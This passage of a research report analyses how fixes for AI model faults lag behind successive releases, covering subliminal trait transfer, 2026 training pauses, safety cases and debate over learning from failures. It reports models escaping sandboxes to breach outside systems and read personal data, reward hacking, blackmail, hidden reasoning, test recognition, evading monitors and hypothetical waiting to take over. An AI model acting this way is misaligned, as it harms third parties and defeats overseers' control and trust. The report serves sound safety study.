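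This fault lasted for a different reason from the goblins in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI found a fix for after that model had begun training. Anthropic apparently had no fix to apply to Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or most of Mythos Preview's training, because nobody had noticed the error. Finishing one model before starting the next would have helped only if somebody had used the extra time to check the graders. The repair was probably a small code change, which engineers can make partway through RL. In the lag formula, D was long and L was close to zero.

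### Learning from earlier models' outputs

Correcting the code may not remove all the effects of an error like this. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic fine-tuned it on transcripts from earlier Claude models. Those models had learned similarly from still earlier ones, going back to models that Anthropic had given some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic says this is the main indirect pressure it knows of on how Mythos Preview's reasoning looks. If the exposure error did teach Mythos Preview to write less openly, its transcripts could pass some of that habit to a successor, even if the successor's graders work perfectly.

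Anthropic says that training a new model on an earlier model's outputs is known to often pass on the earlier model's tendencies. It separately considers the possibility that Mythos Preview might deliberately plant harmful examples in a successor's data, though it has seen essentially no sign that the model has a motive to do so. Anthropic runs automatic filters over much of its training data, though not all, and staff regularly check samples by hand. It considers these reviews only weak protection against deliberate planting.

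A simple word filter can remove mentions of goblins, but other traits may be much harder to find. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's output although the output never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes became a cat enthusiast too, although it had never seen the prompt or any text about cats. They found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and also in a small open Qwen model.

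Traits can also pass through data other than numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that preferences for animals passed through data from all eight new tasks it tested, even after fixed rules and a second AI model had filtered out references to the preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher only paraphrased existing text. Of the five traits tested, two passed to the student strongly, two weakly, and one not significantly. All of that work used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and the paper can't rule out slight differences in meaning that got past its filters.

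Whether the models share a base seems to matter greatly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals would pass between a Qwen model and an OLMo model, which have different bases. The table gives the percentage of the student's answers that showed the preference.

| Teacher | Student | Animal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
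| OLMo | Qwen | Cat | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| OLMo | Qwen | Dog | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| OLMo | Qwen | Tiger | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen | OLMo | Cat | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen | OLMo | Dog | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen | OLMo | Tiger | 11.3 | 6.2 |

The preference weakened in four of the six cases and rose slightly in the other two. The paper's explanation involves steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that engineers can strengthen to make a behaviour more likely. The student seems to absorb the teacher's steering vector from the data. When that vector could not produce a trait directly, the trait didn't pass through the data either. This could explain why a shared base helps, since the direction that represents "cats" in one network may have no meaning in another.

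So a new base may block some faults that would pass easily between two releases on the same base, but it won't do so dependably. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an experiment in which ordinary language carried a trait between models with different architectures. The experiment suggests earlier attempts at such transfer failed partly because they used numbers.

The fine-tuning method may matter as well. To save compute, LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from this method. If that is right, developers who adjust all of a model's weights have less reason to worry. The claim is hard to check for the GPT models in the original experiment because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

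A trait that does transfer might change slightly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers favourite colours and measured how the student's preferences changed across 30 colours. The changes clustered among similar colours, and a student's preference could shift more towards a neighbouring colour than towards the teacher's favourite. If faults transfer in the same way, which nobody has shown, a developer that tests N+1 only for N's exact fault could miss a similar one.

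### Whether inherited traits grow or fade

Training on a predecessor's outputs doesn't by itself seem to strengthen a trait from one generation to the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* describes an experiment by another group that fine-tuned the same base model afresh in each round. The seven traits tested usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing also got worse.

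The goblins did become more common, probably because a reward kept favouring them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this explanation some support. In its experiments, simply fine-tuning models with known faults on their own outputs left sycophancy almost unchanged, with a fall of 0.7 percentage points. Four methods that also scored, selected or revised the outputs made sycophancy worse. Reward hacking fell on average, with or without these extra steps, so training on recycled outputs doesn't strengthen every fault.

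A grader might also pass on a trait of its own. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used an AI judge to score a student model's attempts during RL and found that the judge's trait could reach the student through the scores. The transfer stopped when they removed only the difference in reward between judges. But some pairs of traits showed no clear transfer, and for one pair that transferred to one student, the estimated transfer to another was negative.

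These experiments are weak evidence about whether a tendency to deceive would pass from one commercial model to the next, because they use small models and mostly harmless preferences, and the teacher usually gets its trait from a prompt. But the conditions that favour transfer are common inside AI companies, which may make several releases from one base model and train them on one another's outputs. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports a method that finds and blocks subliminal transfer without harming the student's performance on the task.

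### When reuse helps

Reuse also carries fixes forward. Developers can reuse good fine-tuning examples in successive releases, as Anthropic did with its examples against blackmail. OpenAI said it brought GPT-6 Astra's advances in alignment to the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna by training them in much the same way. Sol and Luna came out 19 days after Astra, far too soon for OpenAI to have developed the same improvements from scratch.

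Developers can also carry tests forward, often faster than training data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI used the incident to design a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after the break-in. Even if the break-in came too late to change much of Astra's training, OpenAI could still check Astra for the older model's fault before releasing it.

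But improvements don't always carry over to the next model. OpenAI simulates long conversations about self-harm and measures the share of a model's replies that follow its policies. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 85.2 per cent after its May update and 96.7 per cent after its June update, but the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1 per cent. OpenAI calls the decline statistically significant, though it saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users. Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model, which OpenAI decided not to release, got worse at honesty and at asking for permission.

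Another benefit of reuse is that experience with N becomes evidence about N+1. Anthropic relies on this in its risk assessment for Mythos Preview. It believes earlier models such as Opus 4.6 could not have reliably hidden a consistent harmful aim over so much use. Since it saw no signs of such an aim after releasing them, its training process probably doesn't tend to produce one. Mythos Preview came from a process similar in the ways Anthropic considers most important for alignment, so it probably doesn't have such an aim either.

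Overlapping training runs hinder repairs much more than they hinder the use of this kind of evidence. A lesson from the public's use of N can help the developer judge whether N+1 is safe to release as long as it arrives before the release decision, even if it comes too late to change N+1's training.

The argument gets weaker as the models become less alike. Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview than in earlier assessments, because capability had increased more since Opus 4.6 than between previous releases. A more capable model might hide something its predecessor could not. When Anthropic tried to produce misaligned models on purpose, it found that small changes to its normal training didn't readily create consistent or subtle harmful aims. But it ran those experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much weaker than Mythos Preview.

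Some risks remain even if N+1 closely resembles N. Somebody could secretly plant harmful examples in the training data for N+1, which would make N's good record misleading. A model might also be so careful to avoid detection that it did nothing suspicious for months. Anthropic thinks this very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, because it would expect less careful failures to have appeared first.

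N's record also provides little evidence about faults that ordinary use doesn't reveal. Anthropic trained three models with the chain-of-thought error, and it couldn't have learned what the graders had access to from a good record for the first two. A developer could try to avoid inherited faults by replacing its data, graders and base model all at once, but it would then know much less about how the new model was likely to behave.

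## Delaying the next model until the last one is understood

A developer could remove most of the lag by waiting to start N+1 until its engineers had found and repaired N's faults, because the fixes would then be ready in time for N+1. But the wait would delay N+1 even if no serious fault turned up.

### When overlap is cheap

Manufacturers face the same choice whenever they could begin one job before finishing another that affects it. Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997), in *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, ask when overlap suits a particular pair of jobs, which goes further than the common advice to overlap jobs as much as possible. Overlap speeds up product development, but without careful management it can also raise costs and make the product worse.

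*Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* uses two concepts to judge whether to start a later job before the earlier one is finished. "Upstream evolution" is how the results of the earlier job change while people are still working on it. "Downstream sensitivity" is how much of the later job they must redo when those results change. For example, if designers change a product after a factory has made the mould for it, the factory has to alter or replace the mould. Starting the mould early is cheap if the design settles quickly and the mould is easy to alter, but expensive if the design keeps changing and each change requires a new mould.

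For an AI developer, the earlier task is finding out what is wrong with one model (N), and the later task is training the next (N+1). Developers learn quickly about faults in N that automated tests already measure, but slowly about faults that are rare or appear only in long sessions. Late findings are very disruptive to pretraining but less so to RL, which is why Anthropic could still change Mythos Preview's training after staff had seen early versions misbehave.

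| | Pretraining of N+1 | RL of N+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in N that tests measure early | Wait for the results, then start | Overlap freely |
| Faults in N that appear late or rarely | Wait, or be ready to restart | Overlap, keep saved copies and change the training as reports arrive |

The F-35, an American fighter aircraft, is a well-known example of expensive overlap between development and production. The US government ordered the first production aircraft in 2007, within a year of the first test flight, and development flight testing went on until 2018. In 2010 a durability test cracked a bulkhead of the F-35B, one of the three versions. A bulkhead is part of the aircraft's frame, so the resulting design change affected aircraft that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had already built as well as later ones. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending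 for Congress, reported that the programme expected to spend about $1.7 billion on reworking aircraft. The government was then planning to buy 289 aircraft, for $57.8 billion, before development flight testing ended. The rework estimate is small compared with that sum, but it doesn't include the cost of delays.

Overlap does less harm in AI in one respect, because a developer can repair one set of weights and copy it, whereas Lockheed Martin had to alter its aircraft one by one. But nobody can yet remove a batch of documents from a finished base model as cleanly as engineers can replace a bulkhead in a finished aircraft. The synthetic documents that Anthropic used against blackmail are the closest thing to a retrofit, but they only reduced the fault.

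### Starting early and being ready to restart

A developer can start training N+1 before it fully understands N, and restart the run if it learns something bad enough about N.

Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips can begin pretraining now or wait a month for the first public reports on N, which have a 20 per cent chance of revealing a fault serious enough to justify a restart. If it starts now and has to restart a month later, it finishes on the same day as if it had waited, but has wasted a month of computing, worth $144 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. Starting now therefore wastes an expected $28.8 million and has an 80 per cent chance of finishing a month sooner, which comes to $36 million for each expected month gained.

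More generally, if p is the probability of a restart, V the value of finishing a month sooner, and C the value of a month's computing in its best other use, starting early pays when:

(1 − p)V > pC

If the developer has no other use for the chips, C is zero and starting early always pays. So a company that cares only about money should usually start early. Safety need not suffer if the company really would restart the run. But a restart becomes harder to believe in as the run goes on, because after three months it would throw away $432 million of computing and delay the release by three months. A promise to restart is more convincing if the developer says before the run which discoveries would make it restart.

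### How long the wait would have to be

A short delay can miss the fix altogether. Take the invented developer that releases a model every four months, with a seven-month lead time for pretraining and a fix that is ready three months after N comes out. If it delays the pretraining of N+1 once, by W months, and every later model moves back by the same amount, N+j comes out in month 4j + W. Its pretraining freezes seven months before that. The fix gets in if 4j + W − 7 is at least 3, or:

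4j + W ≥ 10

| Delay (W) | First model with the fix | Month of its release | Successors released with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N+3 | 12 | 2 |
| 1.5 months | N+3 | 13.5 | 2 |
| 2 months | N+2 | 10 | 1 |
| 6 months | N+1 | 10 | 0 |

A six-week delay makes matters slightly worse. Pretraining of N+2 still starts two weeks too early to include the fix, and the first repaired model comes out six weeks later than it would have without the delay. A delay of eight weeks would get the fix into N+2.

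Even the six-month delay brings the repaired model forward by only two months. Its main benefit is that the developer avoids releasing the two faulty successors it would release with no delay, each probably more capable than N. To get the same benefit every time, the developer could release a model only every ten months instead of every four.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, for several different reasons.

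| Developer | What it held back | When | What it was waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deployment-focused RL | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Tighter controls on research systems |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | Better alignment and security measures |
| OpenAI | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Repairs to its research environments |
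| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Dropped in late September | Better behaviour |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to at least January | Better protection of the weights and better alignment |

OpenAI's August pause followed internal cybersecurity tests in which an unreleased model accessed outside systems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions. It also adopted a rule that the process stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm.

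In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. Reports disagree about the date. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts the incident on 2 September, while SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written news summary, dates the halt from 20 September. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed RL and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which fits a 20 September start.

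OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which the company fixed before restarting training without internet access. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

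These repairs make it harder for a model to escape, but they don't make the next model less likely to try. OpenAI's statement about the 11 days concerns containment. A pause like this can also slow the search for the cause of a fault. OpenAI stopped evaluating its most capable models as well as training them, and engineers who can't run a model have fewer ways to find out why it misbehaves.

The September pause also had little visible effect on releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, while training of its most capable models was paused. If the pause delayed later RL runs by 11 days, lessons from public use of those models had 11 more days to reach those runs. OpenAI expects to need more pauses as the technology develops and new problems arise, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, so this extra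 time may become a regular part of its schedule.

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower, since it stopped training only on the RL environments the company considered higher-risk and let other training continue. A developer can do this when it can tell which environments pose the danger. A narrow pause keeps most of the developer's chips busy and gives engineers time to change those environments before the model learns from them again.

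OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant to the lag, because the problem was the model's trained behaviour. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that on the eve of its developer conference in September, OpenAI dropped plans to release the model after it did worse on safety tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later. If OpenAI built it on the same base, seven weeks was enough for another round of post-training. Outsiders can't tell from those dates how fully OpenAI corrected the fault.

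### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Only Anthropic is known to have delayed pretraining, the stage where learning a lesson late does the most harm. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

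Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. It also moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time.

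It is hard to say how much of the delay was for learning from earlier models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a filing for its stock-market listing on 26 October. According to the blog, the stated purpose in that filing was to protect the weights from theft. The post also complains that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

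The delay does give some lessons more time to reach the next model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If it moved the start of pretraining from 20 November to 1 January, the time available to learn from the public's use of that model grew from 11 days to 53. Fifty-three days would be long enough for a fault like OpenAI's goblins, which may have taken the company about ten days once it investigated GPT-5.4, but much too short for one like the blackmail, which took Anthropic several months to repair.

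In the same essay, Anthropic also committed to a shorter wait. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This could keep a faulty model from helping to build its successor before anyone has examined it closely, though two weeks is shorter than most of the repair times above. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He imagines that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total.

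### Requiring a safety case before training

Companies could also make each wait depend on evidence instead of a date. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before further frontier RL. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

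Requiring a safety case before training would bring AI closer to the practice of older industries, where engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for AI mostly concern the decision to deploy a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that good test results are only part of the argument for its safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed the broader idea that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it.

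OpenAI's rules had mainly covered later stages. In May 2026 its *Frontier Governance Framework* applied risk assessments to released models and, in some cases, to models in internal use. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reported that by November OpenAI required an approved safety justification for every research task in which a model acts as an agent, and had a central system that could stop any such task within 35 seconds.

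Whether a safety case shortens the lag depends on what the developer has to argue. If the developer only has to argue that the model can't escape during training, the lag stays the same, because engineers could prove that and still train N+1 with the graders that caused N's faults.

A safety case about behaviour could do more if the developer had to list every serious fault it knew of in N and show, for each, that N+1's recipe contained the fix or that it was safe to proceed without it. Someone would then be responsible for getting existing fixes to the next team, a job that nobody clearly had at Dogan's vehicle maker. But the list would not have included the error that exposed the chain of thought to Anthropic's graders, because the company hadn't noticed it. To catch that error, the safety case would have had to include a check of what the graders could read.

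The requirement lengthens R in the lag formula by making the developer wait when a serious fix isn't ready. It doesn't change the repair time D or the lead time L. A review just before RL comes too late for some fixes, because the developer has already finished pretraining. Amodei proposes that companies should have to assess risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model, which would also put a review before pretraining. Feakins and colleagues warn against making a separate case for each stage, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

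Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases would restrain companies. The version he criticises requires a company to stop if outside auditors find its argument unconvincing. He says that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement while under great pressure to let work continue, and companies might end up with approval for what they were going to do anyway. His objection is weaker for a narrow claim, such as that engineers have corrected a particular grader, than for the broad claim that a model is safe, because an auditor can check the narrow claim directly.

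### The case against waiting

Idle hardware is the most obvious drawback of waiting, but probably the smallest. At the price assumed earlier, leaving 100,000 chips idle for six weeks would cost about $200 million, though a developer can find other work for most of them. Some could run the experiments needed for repairs, which would shorten D.

Competition is a more serious objection. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. So every company might agree that slowing down would be safer, but none would want to do it first.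 A report summarised by Fudan University similarly concludes that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims.

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos from February to June. Years earlier, the company held back its first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety, as Amodei recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. Anthropic survived both delays, and investors don't seem to have minded the latest one, since the company's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence, though, because an index provider was adding the stock that day and index funds had to buy it.

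The downside of delaying pretraining may also be smaller than it appears. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effects of a delay using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities |
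| 14-day wait after every model | About 2 weeks in the full automation of AI research, 4 weeks in that of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait after every model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

The first figure is so small partly because other research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly low. If he is right, a developer can postpone pretraining by six weeks without falling far behind in capability, but the delay also gives the rest of the world little extra time to prepare. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an international agreement.

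Rivals might slow down too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to copy and fewer ideas to steal. But American rivals would still gain if only one company delayed. Shared limits would address this problem more directly. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed in November that developers agree not to exceed a shared level of capability until they can monitor their models better. They would first have to agree on how to measure capability, and each company tests its models on different data.

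A pause can also leave a developer no better prepared. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to stop progress and then resume from a worse position, and prefers to adjust the speed as risks change. Amodei thinks slowing down is worthwhile only if companies use the time to improve their operations, alignment, understanding of models' internal workings, and testing, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

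Finally, some failures may not exist until somebody trains the next model. OpenAI would not have seen the persistence of its model for long unattended work by studying its earlier models for longer. Waiting therefore has diminishing returns. The first weeks after N's release may reveal many faults that N+1 would share, but after a year most of what remains unknown about N+1 will involve things that N can't do.

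A developer can deal with such failures by training N+1 in stages and limiting what it can do until each round of tests is complete. Anthropic did a little of this when it tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent, but the test missed the worst behaviour. A longer wait at that point might have revealed more about the new model than the same time spent studying its predecessor before pretraining. Delaying the training run therefore makes more sense for faults that need different pretraining data, but for faults that come with new abilities, it is better to wait after the model has acquired them and before many people can use it.

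## Whether a lag of one generation undermines learning from deployment

Suppose a developer doesn't wait, and its fix for a serious fault in N misses N+1. The first model trained with the fix is then N+2, so the generation lag j is 2 and the public receives one more model with the fault. How much this matters depends on how much worse the fault becomes in the stronger model and how much harm people could recover from.

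### How bad an unrepaired fault can get

The following calculation is this report's own. Let s be the harm a fault could do in N, and g the factor by which that harm grows with each release. The last model without the fix comes j − 1 releases after N, so the worst the unrepaired fault could do is:

s × g^(j−1)

Let T be the level of harm from which there is no recovery, for example because nobody would be left in a position to correct the next model. Learning from deployment still works for this fault as long as:

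s × g^(j−1) < T

The last column of the table assumes that T is 1,000 times s.

| Growth in harm per release (g) | Worst case, j = 1 | Worst case, j = 2 | Worst case, j = 3 | Longest lag that stays below T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | s | 2s | 4s | 10 releases |
| 10 | s | 10s | 100s | 3 releases |
| 100 | s | 100s | 10,000s | 2 releases |

If the harm from a fault doubles with each release, a fix that misses one model lets through a fault twice as harmful as the original, which is tolerable unless the harm in N was already close to the limit. If the harm grows 100-fold with each release, missing two models is disastrous. The growth can also vary between releases. If the harm doubles in N+1 and then grows tenfold in N+2, the worst case with a lag of 3 is 20 times the original harm.

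When the invented developer trained twice as fast, its pretraining fix arrived four releases late instead of three. If models still improve at the same rate per month, each release is a smaller jump, so g falls from 2 to about 1.4 and the worst case falls from 4s to 2.8s. But if the faster training also doubles the rate of improvement, g stays at 2 and the worst case rises to 8s.

Nobody knows the real values of s, g or T, and harm may not grow in proportion to scores on capability tests. The formula also leaves out deployment patches, which can limit the harm from a fault that is still in the weights. If a filter stops 95 per cent of a large number of small harms, total harm falls from 4s to 0.2s. The same filter would make a single disaster less likely but no less severe. Filters can also fail to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters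 off* reports one such failure, which lasted eleven months, until April 2026.

Some faults, such as misunderstanding a complicated instruction, shrink as models become more capable. For these, g is below 1, so N is the worst case however late the fix arrives. Other faults first appear in the dangerous model. For those, s is zero in N, so the formula gives a worst case of zero for any lag, even though the dangerous model has the fault.

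### The case for optimism

*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* argues that developers will have many chances to learn. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote it in response to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for something close to a total ban on AI development. He expects models to improve gradually and to pass the human level in different skills at different times, while people give them longer and more independent work. If safety methods are failing, the failures should therefore grow over several generations, well before one that kills everyone. In terms of the formula, he expects a small g and a T many releases away.

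Barak doesn't expect developers to succeed by default. He thinks they might miss many chances by explaining away the failures they see or not fixing them. But he considers it very unlikely that they would get only one serious warning.

The record so far partly supports him. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, one early model used a password it found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing aims beyond their assigned tasks.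 The harm was real but recoverable, and Anthropic's summer pause in riskier training followed.

However, a mild early failure can teach a developer something only once it is found, and one of the four cases went unnoticed for seven months. It happened in January 2026 with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic discovered it in August, after releasing Opus 4.6 itself, Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the incident because it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

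### Several chances within one model

A developer can also learn before it releases N. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, describes the Bumpers approach, in which engineers fine-tune a finished base model and stop several times to look for signs of misalignment. They use many methods at once, such as inspecting the network's internals and trying to provoke bad behaviour. When they find a warning sign, they look for a rough cause, go back as far as necessary in the fine-tuning, and try again with a change aimed at that cause. Monitoring after release provides further checks.

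Anthropic found signs of reward hacking in partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and partially corrected it by adjusting the fine-tuning. A fault caught this way can be repaired in N itself, however far N+1 has got. But the process begins after pretraining, so it can't replace the text the base model learned from. Bowman also accepts that each new attempt might mean throwing away much of an expensive run. The plan would then work only if competitors and regulators left developers enough time.

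Bowman makes four main assumptions:

- Some known technique can detect a dangerously misaligned model before it does irreversible harm.
- Ordinary training could plausibly produce such a model.
- Existing methods can nevertheless align a model adequately, at least under ideal conditions.
- Researchers won't soon understand misalignment well enough to predict which attempts will succeed.

Bowman applies these assumptions only to early systems about as capable as human experts. Systems that reason much better than people might evade the checks in ways no human tester would think of. He hopes that by the time such systems exist, the earlier ones will be doing much of the safety research.

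He doesn't think any single check is reliable, but expects about six good ones to be enough. If each of six checks independently catches a dangerous model half the time, the model has a 1 in 64 chance of passing them all. The danger grows with each new attempt, because a misaligned model gets another chance to pass.

| Checks | Share of dangerous models each catches | Misaligned attempts in a row | Chance that at least one passes every check |
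|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5 | 76% |
| 6 | 50% | 20 | 27% |
| 6 | 95% | 1,000 | 0.0016% |

Bowman thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the checks could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times, while one with only two or three of them might fail after a handful of attempts.

These figures are correct only if the checks fail independently, which may not be true. A model that recognises tests could pass several of them for the same reason. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may understand more about how people monitor them.

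Outside reviewers don't always add an independent check either. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), from the evaluation group METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

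When Bowman wrote the essay, he knew of essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly couldn't have caught. Mythos Preview is a harder case, because its most worrying behaviour appeared in monitored use by staff after the tests had missed it. One of Bowman's later bumpers caught the behaviour, but the audits, which he regards as the main bumpers, did not.

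### The case for pessimism

Yudkowsky replies to Barak that a developer can learn only from failures it survives. He argues that even gradual progress leads from failures people can study to one they can't, and that safety methods must work the first time they face that one. In a passage quoted under Barak's essay, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that earlier tests might mislead because an AI that people can test safely doesn't see itself as having a realistic chance of killing everyone, whereas the AI that safety methods must handle on the first try does.

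Another commenter shows how an AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if its abilities grew steadily. Suppose that its chance of taking over rises from zero by one percentage point a day, and that it will act when it believes the chance has reached 23 per cent. For 22 days the developer sees nothing wrong. If testers could trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, it would act on day 18, when its real chance was 18 per cent. But if it were waiting for 99 per cent, the same trick would expose it only when its real chance was 94 per cent.

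Barak objects that this treats AI as a single system that cares only about taking over. In practice there would be many copies from several companies, and some would probably be caught even if each had judged the risk correctly. He also expects a tendency to pursue hidden aims to show up in smaller ways first, and says he and his colleagues have already seen some of it in current models.

A commenter named Ryan describes a situation in which those smaller signs might stop appearing. AIs with hidden aims are willing to wait for more capable successors to act, and above a certain ability they can reliably avoid detection. Researchers could then study only the weaker ones, which might differ in important ways from those able to hide. If takeover became possible many releases later, researchers would learn nothing new from the models in between. Barak agrees that such behaviour is among the hardest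 to study, but still thinks current models can provide useful evidence, even if it only shows the problem getting worse.

The formula doesn't account well for a possibility that one commenter suggests, which is that failures may become more likely without gradually becoming larger. A disaster whose chance rises from one in a million to one in a thousand could happen without milder ones before it. Barak expects the size of the harm to grow along with other capabilities, and much of the disagreement is about this point.

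Developers may also remove the visible signs of a fault and leave its cause in place. They have a commercial reason to, because customers complain about the behaviour they can see. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped resorting to blackmail in the tests but behaved worse than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. If a developer mistakes a result like that for a repair, it will think the lag has ended while the remaining fault keeps growing by a factor of g with every release.

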